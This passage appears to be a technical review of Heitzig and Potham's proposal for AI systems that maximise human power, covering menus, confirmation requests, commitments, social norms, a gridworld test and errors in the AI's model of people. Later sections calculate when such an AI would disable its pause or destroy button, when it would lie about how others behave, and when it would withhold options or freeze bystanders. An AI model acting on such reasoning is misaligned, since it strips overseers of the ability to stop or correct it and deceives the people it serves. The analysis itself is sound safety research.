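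The calculation also assumes a flat list. Suppose the gym has 100 plans and the assistant sorts them into ten groups of ten. At β_h = 3, the member picks the right plan within the right group 69% of the time. This makes the right group worth 0.69 to them, so they pick it 47% of the time and end up with the right plan 32% of the time. If the extra step takes no noticeable time, their power at ζ = 2 is 3.4 bits, compared with 1.5 bits for the unsorted list of 100 and 2.4 bits for the best short list. An AI with this objective would have reason to organise options as well as limit them.

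### Asking for confirmation

A person may give an order by mistake, so the AI can gain by checking. In Heitzig and Potham's example, someone wants the AI to do either A or B and gives the wrong answer with probability ε each time the AI asks. The AI decides in advance to require k matching answers, counting the original order. It acts if all k agree and starts again otherwise.

All k answers are right with probability p_k = (1 − ε)^k, and all are wrong with probability ε^k. The remaining probability, q_k = 1 − p_k − ε^k, is the chance of another round. Each answer takes one time step, so the person's capability for whichever task they want is

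C = γ_h^k·p_k / (1 − γ_h^k·q_k)

The 2025 version leaves out the first γ_h^k. It discounts the rounds that fail but not the one that succeeds, so it penalizes checking less. The next table compares the two versions for γ_h = 0.99 and an error rate of 10%.

| Confirmation requests | Capability, 2026 version | Capability, 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| 1 | **0.964** | 0.984 |
| 2 | 0.958 | **0.988** |
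| 3 | 0.941 | 0.980 |

One request is best in the 2026 version and two in the 2025 version. In both, the first request brings most of the benefit, and the difference between one and two requests is less than 0.01.

Under soft maximisation, such small differences hardly affect what the AI does. Suppose the AI can make up to three requests, with β_r = 5, ζ = 2 and the aversion parameters at 1. In the 2026 version, it would make one request 31% of the time, two 30%, three 25% and none 14%. The prediction that it will ask exactly once holds only if β_r is much higher.

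The best number of requests rises with the error rate and then falls. In the 2026 version, it is zero at an error rate of 1%, one at 10% and two at 40%. At 50% it returns to zero, because the answers then contain no information, so asking only wastes time. A very impatient person also gets no requests. The AI does eventually act, because a person would have no power over A or B if it never carried out their orders.

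Heitzig and Potham give a further reason to check with the person before an irreversible action. Until the AI acts, the person can still choose either option, so an AI that values later power gains something from the delay. Their numerical example excludes this effect by setting γ_r to zero. It also assumes that mistakes are independent from one answer to the next, but someone who orders a cancellation because they have misread the contract will probably confirm it.

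### Making commitments

People can use an AI better if they know how it will respond. Suppose the gym assistant can pause the membership or move it to an off-peak plan, and the member may want either one. The assistant can label two buttons and commit to following the labels, act without asking, or leave the buttons unlabelled and decide privately what each one does. At β_h = 3 and ζ = 2, Heitzig and Potham's 2025 equations give these results.

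| What the assistant does | Chance of a pause if wanted | Chance of the off-peak plan if wanted | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits to labelled buttons | 95% | 95% | 0.86 bits |
| Moves the member off-peak without asking | 0% | 100% | 0 bits |
| Leaves the buttons unlabelled | 50% | 50% | −1 bit |

The assistant therefore prefers to commit without knowing which change the member wants. This preference depends on the member being able to use the labels. If β_h were below 0.88, the member would press the wrong button so often that acting without asking would give them more power by this measure.

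The 2025 model makes the unusual assumption that the person expects the AI to do the worst thing, from their point of view, that it has not ruled out. With unlabelled buttons, either press might bring the wrong result, so both look worthless and the member presses at random. The assumption makes no difference in this example, because a member who thought either response equally likely would also press at random. Heitzig and Potham say they chose it "not for realism" but for the incentive it creates. Each action the AI rules out can only improve the worst case, so promises become valuable whatever the person's goal is.

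The premise matters more when people have experience with the AI. Suppose the left button has paused the membership every time, although the assistant never promised that it would. A real member would learn to rely on it. In the 2025 model, unless a designer had added this learned behavior to the part that describes habits, the member would still press at random. The AI would then underestimate what the member can already do and overestimate the benefit of a formal promise. To the extent that a designer adjusts a human model to produce good incentives, it predicts people's behavior less accurately.

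In their 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham drop the worst-case premise. They prove that committing is at least as good as any alternative for an AI that always picks the best action and interacts with one perfectly rational person. The proof assumes that the person considers possible any action the AI hasn't ruled out, and that the person's goals don't depend on whether the AI makes a promise. The AI can promise to do what it would have done anyway, which lets the person plan around it. The human model may now include what people learn from the AI's past behaviour.

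In the proof, the AI can commit to a plan that covers every situation, but it could rarely explain such a plan to anyone. If it has only a few buttons, it has to choose a few plans that together serve as many goals as possible. Heitzig and Potham suggest grouping the goals by which plan serves them best, then improving the plan for each group in turn. They also argue that their AI would tend to follow social norms, because it expects people to rely on others following them.

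### The gridworld experiment

In 2025, Heitzig and Potham tested the objective in a small grid world with one robot and one simulated human. A locked door stood between the human and a goal square, and only the robot could fetch the key and open the door. The robot did not know which square the human wanted to reach and treated every open square as a possible goal. The human's power therefore depended mainly on how many squares they could reach reliably.

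In the first phase of training, the robot learned a model of how the human would move towards each possible goal, with some random moves. In the second, it used this model to calculate the human's power and learned which of its own actions increased that power. The researchers set ζ to 2, ξ to 1, η to 1.1, β_r to 5 and both discount factors to 0.99. In all five training runs, each from a different random starting point, the robot learned to pick up the key, unlock the door and then move out of the human's way.

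The last step is the most informative, because the robot received no reward for politeness. It moved out of the doorway because standing there kept the human from reaching the squares beyond. The experiment shows that a learning algorithm can find a helpful sequence of actions from the power measure alone, at least in a world small enough for the algorithm to store a separate value for every situation.

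The experiment does not show that this objective works better than others. Opening the door also increases empowerment and the number of squares the human can reach, so robots with simpler objectives might have learned the same behaviour, but the researchers did not test any for comparison. The aversion to inequality between people had no effect because there was only one human. The robot's model correctly described the simulated human it trained with, so the experiment did not test what happens when the model is wrong. No real people took part. The results on menus, confirmation and commitments come from calculations, not from this experiment.

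In 2026, Heitzig and Potham announced a companion paper on estimating human power in larger environments and testing the approach empirically. In the November follow-up, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues instead compare measures of power, and they do not claim that any measure is a safe objective for an AI.

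## Social norms as part of the human model

Whether a person can reach a goal often depends on how other people behave. A gym member can count on a turn on the treadmill because others wait for theirs, and can drive there safely because oncoming cars keep to the other side. A model that predicts what people would do if they had a given goal must therefore include *social norms*, patterns of behaviour that people expect of one another and mostly keep to.

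### What makes a pattern a norm

Queueing and keeping right are norms that are easy to mistake for simple preferences. Most people in a queue would rather be at the front, and most drivers don't mind which side of the road they use as long as everyone else uses the same one. If someone joins the back of the queue 95% of the time, an AI that missed the norm and used the Boltzmann formula with β = 1 would infer that they value waiting about 3 units more than being served at once.

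A habit differs from a norm in how others react when someone breaks it. Nobody minds if a member who always uses the same locker picks another one, but people object to a queue-jumper or a driver on the wrong side of the road. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, describe norms as resting on people's beliefs about what others think they should do. People enforce these expectations by criticising or excluding those who violate them, or by criticising themselves. An assistant that mistook queueing for a bad habit might try to help the member stop queueing.

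Unlike a law, a norm needs no authority to issue it, only people's expectations. Traffic law requires drivers to keep right, but in many places people also keep right on crowded staircases, where no law applies. Even where a law exists, the rule that people enforce can differ from the official one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that deciding whether a driver has broken a speed limit may depend on visibility or on whether children were nearby.

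A moral rule applies even where nobody follows it. Endangering other drivers is wrong in every country, but drivers avoid it by keeping right in France and left in Britain. Queueing is closer to morality because it is a way of being fair, but a shop could be just as fair by handing out numbered tickets.

### Where norms enter the calculation

Norms appear in two parts of the human model that Heitzig and Potham proposed in 2025. The first is μ, a person's beliefs about how other people will act. The model assumes that someone with goal g judges each action a by

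Q(s, g, a) = E_μ[min E(U(s′, g) + γ_h·V(s′, g))]

E_μ is the average over what the person expects others to do. The minimum is the result of the worst action that the AI has not ruled out. The inner E is the average over the possible next states s′. U is 1 if the goal is attained and 0 otherwise, and V is the value of continuing from s′.

The second part is the default policy π⁰, which the person follows with probability ν. It includes norms that they follow without thinking. A driver who keeps right because they expect oncoming cars to do so is relying on μ, while one who keeps right on an empty road is following π⁰.

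The AI uses μ only to predict what the person will do. It uses its own forecast of how everyone else will behave to estimate whether the person will succeed. Suppose a British visitor to France expects other drivers to keep left. The AI predicts that the visitor will keep left too and will probably crash, so it rates their capability to reach any destination as low. This gives the AI a reason to correct the visitor's belief.

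### Why the AI would keep to norms itself

Heitzig and Potham argue that an AI with their objective would tend to follow norms without being instructed to. For example, if most people expect others to keep right, keeping right helps them with almost any goal, so the AI predicts that they will. If the AI kept left, it would cause collisions and reduce people's power, so it keeps right too.

The effect can be large. Suppose a driver with β = 3 expects 95% of other drivers to keep right, and a collision would prevent the driver from attaining any goal. Keeping right is then worth 0.95 to the driver and keeping left 0.05, so the driver keeps right 94% of the time even without a habit. An AI that keeps left when it meets this driver lowers the driver's power by almost 8 bits at ζ = 2, so even under soft maximisation it would practically never keep left.

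The argument changes when the AI meets one person on an otherwise empty road. The person has no other drivers to form expectations about, and expects the worst from the AI unless it makes a promise. The next table gives the chance that the two pass safely, again with β = 3.

| What the AI does | Person has no habit | Person keeps right out of habit half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps right without promising to | 50% | 75% |
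| Promises to keep right | 95% | 98% |
| Promises to keep left | 95% | 48% |

Without a habit, both promises work equally well, so the AI has no reason to prefer the local norm. The habit in π⁰ breaks the tie, so the AI both promises to follow the norm and follows it.

In their 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham repeat the argument as a hypothesis, without a formal analysis, on the condition that the AI models people's expectations correctly. They add that a simple AI that maximised empowerment would ignore norms. In both papers, they limit the claim to norms that generally help people attain their goals. Keeping right clearly does this, because everyone gains when drivers use the same side, but it is less clear that queueing does, because a queue mostly determines who waits.

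Suppose an assistant is in a queue to collect something for its owner, with five people ahead of it. If it pushes in at the front, its owner saves five minutes and each of the others loses one. If everyone starts with equal power, the delay affects all their goals equally, γ_h is 0.99 per minute and ζ = 2, then the owner gains 0.145 bits of power and each of the others loses 0.029. With ξ = 1, pushing in lowers combined power by only 0.0014 bits, so at β_r = 5 the assistant would jump the queue almost half the time.

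An assistant has a stronger reason to wait in a queue if it predicts that pushing in would start an argument or lead people who see it to stop queueing. But it then follows the norm only as far as its model captures these indirect effects.

### A norm that keeps one person at home

Some norms prevent people from attaining goals. Suppose Mara and Tom can each attain one goal for certain, staying at home. The AI has one car to give away, which would let either of them travel. People in their village expect women not to travel alone, a norm that doesn't apply to Tom. The AI's model predicts that Mara would follow this norm 90% of the time even if she wanted to travel.

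Without the car, each has log₂ 1 = 0 bits of power. With ζ = 2, the car would change this to

- Mara: log₂(1² + 0.1²) = log₂ 1.01 ≈ 0.014 bits
- Tom: log₂(1² + 1²) = 1 bit

The AI therefore prefers to give the car to Tom. Its aversion to inequality does not prevent this, because the two people start out equally powerful. The next table shows how the result depends on the strength of the norm, with ξ = 1, β_r = 5 and only one period counted.

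| Chance that Mara would travel if she wanted to | Power the car would give her | Chance that the AI gives it to Tom |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.014 bits | 80% |
| 50% | 0.32 bits | 71% |
| 90% | 0.86 bits | 54% |
| 100% | 1 bit | 50% |

Even a weak norm counts against Mara. Suppose the AI had more gifts to hand out, each adding one goal that Tom could attain for certain and Mara only 10% of the time. If it always chose the best option, Tom would receive the first nine before the gap between them was wide enough for inequality aversion to favour her. At ξ = 2, he would receive the first four.

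This result is awkward for an objective inspired by the economist Amartya Sen's capability approach, which judges how well off people are by what they are able to do and be. Heitzig and Potham cite Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum in support of a duty to empower others, especially those with little power. Both thinkers criticised measures of welfare that count satisfied desires, partly because people who have long had few options may stop wanting what they cannot have (*adaptive preferences*). Such a measure would not count being unable to travel as a loss for a woman who no longer thinks about travelling.

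The power measure avoids part of this problem. Travelling stays on the list of Mara's possible goals whether or not she wants to travel, with the same weight as for Tom. But her adaptation to the norm still affects the calculation, because the calculation uses a prediction of how she would act. An AI in an assistance game might give Tom the car for a different reason, because it had seen no sign that Mara wanted to travel.

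Sen contrasted a person who is fasting, and could eat, with one who is starving and cannot. If Mara's neighbours would stop her at the edge of the village, the car gives her little power, and an AI that ignored this would overestimate what it could do for her. If she would stay at home out of conviction or habit, she can travel, and a capability of 0.1 understates her freedom. The formula gives the same result in both cases because it uses only the probability that she attains the goal.

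A designer could calculate people's capabilities as if they had no internalised norms. But this would also remove the habit of driving on the right, and the AI would misjudge how safely people drive. The designer would have to decide which norms limit a person and which express that person's choices, but Heitzig and Potham wanted to keep such judgements about meaning to a minimum. An AI could also try to weaken the norm, but that would involve changing what people expect of each other.

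### Inferring norms from behaviour

The 90% in Mara's case has to come from somewhere. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, developed a way for an AI to infer norms by watching people. It assumes that everyone shares one set of norms, that others know these norms for certain, and that people otherwise pursue their own interests. When several people pass up something they would normally want, the likely explanation is a norm:

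P(norm | actions) ∝ P(actions | norm)·P(norm)

Suppose an apple on a neighbour's land is worth 1 unit, and breaking a norm against taking it would subtract 4 units. With β = 1, a passer-by leaves the apple 27% of the time if there is no such norm and 95% if there is. An observer who initially gives the norm a 5% probability will raise this to 97% after seeing five people leave the apple.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested the method in a simulated world where agents pick apples and a nearby river becomes polluted unless someone cleans it. Three experienced agents followed five norms. These included prohibitions, such as not taking apples from someone else's territory, and obligations, such as a farmer's duty to pay a cleaner. A fourth agent considered 68 possible norms and learned most of the real ones within 300 steps, while earlier trial-and-error methods need millions.

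At the end, the learner had found 83% of the real norms, but only 32% of the norms it inferred were real, or about four correct norms and nine false ones. Some of the false norms overlapped with real ones. Others came from mistaking a side effect for a rule. For example, the learner inferred that nobody was allowed to move when the river was more than 55% polluted, because regular cleaning kept pollution from ever getting that high.

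The learner also missed a real obligation, the farmers' duty to pay their cleaners, because it could not distinguish a duty that people find hard to fulfil from one that does not exist. Farmers had to run after their cleaners to pay them and often failed, so after 300 steps the learner gave this norm an average probability of only 0.4.

An AI observing Mara's village could make either kind of mistake. If no woman there has ever had a car and the AI overlooks this, it may infer a norm from their lack of opportunity. It would then predict that Mara would have little use for a car, give it to Tom, and never see the evidence that would correct the mistake.

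In another experiment, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan gave agents limited lifespans and replaced those that died with inexperienced ones. A prohibition on overpicking apples survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps. The agents eventually forgot the obligations even when each lived for 600 steps, because each obligation applied to only a few agents and the others rarely saw anyone fulfil it. A group that began without shared norms also came to agree on some, many of which had no useful function.

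In the main experiment, norms raised the group's total reward and kept more fields productive. However, the researchers gave the agents an internal penalty for breaking any norm they believed in. The experiments therefore show how agents can learn norms, but not why a selfish agent would follow them.

### Rules that signal enforcement

Norms without a direct benefit are a particular problem for an AI that values only the goals people can attain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call them "silly rules", but stress that they can mean a great deal to those who follow them. Their example is the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil, whose men spend at least four hours a day making and repairing arrows. The men smoke every part of the arrows over a fire, including the feathers, and use only dark feathers. In one season, they carried 402 arrows on nine trips and used nine of the arrows.

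An AI that learned arrow-making by inverse reinforcement learning might keep only the steps that make an arrow fly well, and so break the group's rules for making arrows. One man in the village makes longer arrows with bright feathers. The other villagers mock him, and he is the only man who does not socialise with them.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that such rules help people judge whether their group still enforces the rules that matter. In their model, group members meet in pairs, and some always help punish rule-breaking while others never do. Membership is worthwhile if enough members punish. Nobody knows the exact share, so each member estimates it from what they observe and leaves if membership doesn't look worthwhile.

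Suppose a rumour leaves a member with beliefs equivalent to having seen four people who punish and six who don't. They estimate that 40% punish, although the true share is 70%. If seven of the next ten people they encounter punish, the estimate rises to 55%. With important rules alone, collecting this evidence might take ten months. If there are nine silly rules for each important one, and every rule comes up equally often, it takes one month, so the member is more likely to stay long enough to learn that most people punish.

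In simulations with groups of 100, those with many silly rules that were easy to follow and enforce better survived false alarms that too few members were punishing violations. They also broke up sooner when the share of members who punished really had fallen too low, which is an advantage because staying then does members more harm than good. When the rules were more burdensome to follow and enforce, groups with many silly rules collapsed quickly while those with the fewest survived. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) extends the idea to reinforcement learning agents.

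The simulations do not show that the Awá's rules exist for this reason, but they do show how Heitzig and Potham's AI could damage a group by skipping a rule that seems pointless. No violation directly reduces anyone's power, but if people see that nobody objects, they may start to doubt that anyone enforces the important rules either. To account for this, the AI would need a model of how people judge enforcement as well as a list of norms.

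### Norms in place of preferences

Another approach is to make norms the standard for the AI's behaviour instead of treating them only as facts about people. Heitzig and Potham expect their AI to act "appropriately", and cite a 2024 theory of appropriateness by Joel Leibo and others. If appropriateness were the standard, an assistant would queue because people queue at counters, without calculating how many bits of power queueing saves. But in Mara's village, many people might consider it appropriate to give the car to Tom.

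In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) propose a standard that depends less on local custom. They argue that people's preferences are a poor target for a general-purpose AI because people construct them from reasons and values, and because they change over time and between situations. They think an AI should instead meet the standards of its social role, such as those of a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake in that role should negotiate and agree on the standards.

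This could change the result for Mara. If the AI ran a car-lending scheme, the people affected might agree that it should treat applicants equally, whatever it predicts about their behaviour. Mara would then have the same chance as Tom even if the AI's model of her were wrong. But if she has adapted to the norm, or fears her neighbours, she may agree to a rule that excludes her.

Critics of this approach object that norms do little good if an AI follows them to the letter. People apply rules sensibly because they understand what the rules are for, and an AI that understood this well enough would have learned much of what it needs to know about human values anyway. Defenders reply that an AI could consider several interpretations of a rule and ask people which one they mean when these conflict. They add that it could learn the unstated limits of its role from people's behaviour and judgements,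 which they think is easier than learning everyone's values.

A second objection is that people made their norms for one another. The rules on lobbying a government, for example, may work only because nobody can write a million persuasive letters in a day. Defenders answer that AI systems will mostly help with existing kinds of work at first, so people will have time to adapt the rules. They concede that the objection is much stronger if AI takes over most of the economy quickly.

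Critics also worry about freezing current norms, or letting a majority agree to exploit a minority. Requiring unanimity would not solve this, because people might never agree on anything. Defenders want AI systems to follow what people would accept after fair deliberation, and to propose changes to norms without imposing them. This would allow the village's norm to change, but it leaves open who decides whether a deliberation was fair.

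*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) offers a partial answer to the problem of literal rule-following. It treats rules as stored results of agreements that people have made or would make, which save them from negotiating each case again. When circumstances change, an AI can reconsider what the people affected would agree to. For instance, a sign that reserves a road for emergency vehicles may no longer serve its purpose once the emergency is over. To disregard the sign, the AI has to judge correctly that the emergency is over and that the people affected would agree to other vehicles using the road.

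### Using language models as a source of norms

Designers might obtain norms from language models, which are trained on many descriptions of how people behave. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest that a language model could supply the starting probabilities for possible norms, or judge whether an action complies with a norm written in plain language. Heitzig and Potham write that systems based on language models already understand social norms, citing a 2024 contest in which language agents had to cooperate. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, however, reports that even the most advanced systems still struggle to follow and interpret human rules. *Reading the Room* (2026) examines the challenges of giving language models what it calls normative competence.

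A model that does well in a contest may still be wrong about how norms differ between cultures or how they change. The power measure also requires predictions of how people act under those norms. To decide who gets the car, the AI would need to estimate how often a woman in that village would keep to the norm if she wanted to travel and had the means, and whether her neighbours or her own convictions would keep her at home. A language model could describe the norm perfectly and still put Mara's chance of travelling at 10% when it is 90%.

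## What a power-increasing agent does when its human model is wrong

When an AI maximises human power, errors in its human model change what it offers people, what it withholds from them and whether it lets them stop it. We can calculate the size of these errors in simple cases using the formulas in Heitzig and Potham (2026), with ζ set to 2 and the aversion parameters ξ, η and ρ set to 1.

### Too many options or too few

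Suppose the gym assistant decides how many plans to show a member, and each plan would attain a different goal. The best number is about e^β_h − 1, so a modest mistake about β_h leads to a large mistake in how many plans to show.

| True β_h | Assumed β_h | Plans offered | Power the AI expects | Power the member gets | Chance of picking the intended plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 1.1 bits | 1.1 bits | 60% |
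| 2 | 4 | 54 | 3.8 bits | −0.3 bits | 12% |
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 1.1 bits | 2.3 bits | 92% |
| 4 | 4 | 54 | 3.8 bits | 3.8 bits | 51% |

The second row is a case of *overload*, where the assistant overestimates the member and offers so many plans that the member has less power than the 0 bits a single plan would give. The third row is a case of *paternalism*, where the assistant underestimates a capable member and puts 48 goals out of their reach.

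The member loses about the same amount from either mistake, 1.4 or 1.5 bits. The losses differ more if the designer raises ζ to get shorter menus. At ζ = 5, an assistant that assumes a β_h of 4 offers 13 plans. If the true value is 2, the member loses 3.3 bits compared with the best menu, while the opposite mistake loses the member 1.4 bits.

The mistakes also affect the AI's other decisions differently. In the overload case, the AI overrates its menu by about 4 bits, so it will prefer offering the menu over other help that would do more good. In the paternalism case, it underrates what the member can do and may put effort into protecting them from choices they could handle.

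Watching the member choose does little to correct either mistake. The assistant sees which plan they pick, but it has no belief about which one they wanted, so a wrong pick looks the same as a right one. If the member cancels a month later, they may have picked the wrong plan or their goals may have changed.

### Whether people can stop the AI

Heitzig and Potham also examine an AI that can disable its own pause and destroy buttons. A person has y bits of power while the AI is working, and only x bits while it is paused or destroyed. Each enabled button adds 1 bit because it gives the person one more choice. The AI expects the person to want it paused with probability p at each step, and to destroy it with probability q. Heitzig and Potham conclude that the AI will usually disable the destroy button, and will leave the pause button enabled unless p, q or the gap y − x is too large.

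How large is too large follows from their objective. With one person and ξη = 1, a period in which the person has I bits of power carries a penalty of 2^(−I). If the AI disables both buttons, the penalty is 2^(−y) in every period. If it enables only the pause button, the average penalty is

(1 − γ_r·p)·2^(−(y+1)) + γ_r·p·2^(−(x+1))

Enabling the button is better if this is less than 2^(−y). Multiplying both sides by 2^(y+1) and rearranging gives

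γ_r·p·(2^(y−x) − 1) < 1

The 2026 paper derives a much weaker condition because of a slip in its proof. The proof uses y^(−ξη) as the penalty, but the paper's equations give 2^(−ξηy). The first expression would be right if y were the number of attainable goals, but y is in bits in the proof, which adds 1 for each button. The rest of the algebra is correct. The next table compares the two versions for γ_r = 0.99, with y = 100 in the paper's version, as in its numerical example.

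| Power lost during a pause | Highest p at which the AI keeps the button | Highest p according to the paper's proof |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | any | any |
| 2 bits | 34% | 50% |
| 3 bits | 14% | 33% |
| 5 bits | 3.3% | 19% |
| 10 bits | 0.1% | 9% |

Heitzig and Potham simulated the case in the last row and report a limit of about 1 in 11. With the corrected penalty, the limit is about 1 in 1,000. If each step is a day, an AI that adds 10 bits to someone's power will tolerate being paused for one day in about three years, because a day with 10 fewer bits counts as heavily as a thousand ordinary days. Their qualitative conclusion still holds, but the AI gives up the pause button far sooner than they suggest, and a more useful AI gives it up sooner than a less useful one.

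The limit for the destroy button is even stricter. With a gap of 3 bits and hardly any pauses, the AI enables the button only if it expects the person to press it less often than about once in 3,000 steps.

Whether people can stop the AI therefore depends on its estimates of the gap and of how often people will want a pause. If the gap is 3 bits, the limit is 14%, so the button should stay when people want a pause 5% of the time. An AI that predicts 20% will remove it. So will an AI that correctly predicts 5% but believes the gap is 6 bits, because that lowers the limit to 1.6%. An AI could easily make the second mistake by underestimating how well people manage without help.

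The overload example shows how an error in the assistant's model of a person can lead it to disable the button that would protect them from that error. Suppose the member, whose true β_h is 2, would use a leaflet with six plans whenever they paused the assistant. A pause would raise their power from −0.3 to 1.1 bits. The assistant assumes a β_h of 4, so it believes that a pause would lower their power from 3.8 to 2.3 bits. It will keep the pause button only if it expects to be paused at most 57% of the time. Once it learns that the member has noticed how much better the leaflet works and wants the assistant paused nearly all the time, it will disable the button.

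Here, the person's wish to stop the AI only raises p, and nothing in the calculation leads the AI to check whether it has overestimated y. In the off-switch game, by contrast, the AI can take that wish as evidence that its plan is bad.

### Incentives that remain when the model is accurate

Even when its human model is correct, the AI has some unwelcome incentives, such as the incentive to move people into situations where β_h is higher. With the best menu in each case, a member has 0.1 bits of power at β_h = 1 and 2.4 bits at β_h = 3. An assistant could raise β_h by explaining how the plans differ. It could also discourage members from going to parties or falling in love, if people choose less reliably at such times, because going to a party is only one goal on the list and clear thinking helps with all of them. Heitzig and Potham suggest that an AI might estimate β_h from observations,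 and cite research that classifies mental workload from brain recordings. This would improve the estimates, but the AI would still have an incentive to raise β_h.

The AI also has reason to withhold things that people could use to harm themselves. Suppose a member has 3 bits of power, and access to an unsupervised climbing wall would raise it to 4. If they fall, they will have 0. Counting a single period, the AI gives access if

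(1 − h)·2^(−4) + h < 2^(−3)

where h is the chance of a fall. This holds when h is below 6.7%. An AI that simply maximised average power would allow up to 25%. If the true chance is 2% and the AI puts it at 10%, the member loses a bit of power for no good reason. Heitzig and Potham expect the AI to be even more reluctant to provide the means to harm others, because of its aversion to inequality.

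Deception can also increase people's power. Heitzig and Potham note that the AI might give people false beliefs about one another where accurate beliefs would leave everyone with less power. Suppose 40% of gym members put the weights back after use. Members are more willing to do this when they think others do, so for each 10 points by which they overestimate that figure, the true share rises by 6 points. If the assistant announces that 90% put the weights back, the true share rises to 70%. This raises power from 0.21 to 0.58 bits for a member who has one goal they are certain to attain and another that depends on finding the weights in place. An assistant with β_r = 5 that had to announce either the true 40% or 90% would announce 90% about 78% of the time.

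The agent's model of the members is correct throughout, and they benefit by the agent's own measure. The lie would have a downside for the agent only if its model also predicted that members might find out and stop trusting the agent.

Another side effect is that the AI may gain power itself, which the objective does not count. An AI that does research and shares all its findings may produce some that only it can understand. It would then gain more power than the people it works for, without having sought any. Heitzig and Potham have listed this effect since 2025, and in 2026 they write that whether it is a problem is debatable as long as people gain power too.

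### Wishful thinking and self-fulfilling predictions

An AI can raise its estimate of human power by changing the world or by changing its beliefs about people. Raising the assumed β_h from 2 to 4 increases the best attainable score in the menu example from 1.1 to 3.8 bits and takes no effort. Heitzig and Potham call this danger "wishful thinking". In 2026, they extended the warning from the parameters that describe people to the choice of possible goals and the world model's level of detail.

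Wishful thinking could arise if the pressure to score well influences the part of the system that learns about people. One precaution is to train that part only on how well it predicts behaviour. The two training phases in the 2025 grid-world experiment partly separate this part from that pressure, but the first phase derives behaviour from assumed values of β_h and the other parameters. If those values are too optimistic, the separation does not correct them.

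Even a model trained only for accuracy will overestimate people in some situations, and an AI that searches for high scores will tend to find those situations, as with the gym contracts.

A prediction can also change the behaviour it is about. Suppose members get better at comparing plans with practice. An assistant that underestimates them shows only six plans, so they get little practice and their β_h stays low. The data then support the assistant's prediction, although a longer menu would have proved it wrong. Researchers call such predictions *performative*. Heitzig and Potham consider them unavoidable in models that an AI uses to make decisions, and suggest counterfactual queries as a possible remedy. A designer might use the model to predict how members would choose after a year of seeing 20 plans, whatever the assistant intends to do. That prediction could still be wrong if no member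 has ever spent a year seeing that many plans.

### People whom the AI is not trying to help

Yang and colleagues used grid worlds to test what happens when an assistant has a model of bystanders but no concern for them. They compared an assistant that maximised its user's empowerment with one that inferred the user's goal and acted on it. The table gives the share of 100 random layouts in which a bystander lost empowerment.

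| What the assistant could do | Maximises empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The two objectives differ significantly only in the last two rows, where the assistant has more ways to act. The researchers attribute the 96% to the goal-inferring assistant treating the bystander's movements as noise that interferes with the user's goal, which it can remove by freezing the bystander. The other assistant assumed that the bystander moves at random when it calculated the user's empowerment, so it already allowed for interference and had less reason to prevent it.

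If this explanation is right, a wrong human model protected the bystander. The simulated bystanders planned routes to their own goals rather than moving at random. An assistant that predicted those routes accurately might have found moments when freezing the bystander would help its user. Nobody has tested this, but it is a reason to doubt that improving a human model always makes an AI safer for everyone.

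In the layouts with the greatest harm, the assistants disempowered bystanders in several ways. One pushed boxes towards a bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another arranged boxes into a narrow passage and stayed in it. A third left a bystander trapped in a corner because its user never needed to go there. This last case counts as harm partly because the reference assistant acts at random and would sometimes move the box by accident. An assistant that did nothing would also have left the bystander trapped.

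Yang and colleagues tried to fix this with an objective that adds the user's and the bystander's empowerment with equal weight. They generated 110 layouts, and in 106 of them the ordinary empowerment-maximising assistant disempowered the bystander, a much higher share than in the main test. The joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. It also significantly reduced the user's reward.

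Heitzig and Potham's objective also includes bystanders, and it gives more weight to people with less power. That weight depends on the AI's human model too, so the AI will give too little weight to the losses of people whose power it overestimates. At ξ = 1, the importance of a small loss halves with each additional bit of power that the AI thinks a person has. If it thinks a bystander has 3 bits when they have 1, it will treat such a loss as a quarter as serious as it is. The AI may also know least about bystanders, since Yang and colleagues warn that when there are many, an assistant could not realistically know what actions each one has available.

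### Testing the proposed safeguards

Heitzig and Potham rely on soft maximisation, which adds randomness to the choice of action, to limit the damage from errors in the model. In the menu example, soft maximisation increases the damage. An assistant that assumes a β_h of 4 rates a menu of 100 plans at 3.7 bits, almost as high as its top-rated menu, which has 54 plans and is rated at 3.8. If each menu size is a separate action, with no upper limit, there are also many more long menus than short ones, so an assistant with β_r = 5 offers more than 54 plans about three times in four. A member with a true β_h of 2 then has −0.9 bits on average, compared with −0.3 if the assistant always chose its top-rated menu. Adding randomness helps only if the actions it makes more likely are safer than the top-rated one.

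Soft maximisation does not protect the pause button either. Suppose the AI believes that a pause would reduce its objective by 10 bits and expects one 5% of the time. If it decides once and for all, it rates disabling the button 4.7 bits higher than keeping it. At β_r = 5, the odds against the AI keeping the button are more than ten million to one. Soft maximisation restrains the AI when its estimates are close together, but a badly wrong model can produce estimates that are far apart.

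To discourage lying, Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the AI for the divergence between what people believe about others and how the AI predicts those others will behave. Suppose the penalty on the gym assistant is twice the KL divergence in bits. Announcing that 90% of members put the weights back is then no longer worthwhile, and the best option is to announce 70%, in which case 58% actually do. A heavier penalty would shrink the lie further but not remove it, because for small lies the penalty grows with the square of the lie's size, while the benefit grows in proportion to its size.

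The penalty also treats the AI's predictions as true. If the AI wrongly predicts that only 20% of members will put the weights back, it has an incentive to persuade everyone of this, and its prediction may then start to come true.

**Planning for the AI's failure.** In an appendix, Heitzig and Potham propose that the AI assume a small chance at every step that it will stop working, or that it will become corrupted and start to reduce human power. The first assumption discourages the AI from making people depend on it. Suppose the assistant could do everything for the member, who would then have 10 bits of power while it works and 1 bit if it fails. It could instead teach the member, who would then have 6 bits while it works and 4 if it fails. Over a single period, teaching is better once the chance of failure exceeds 3.2%.

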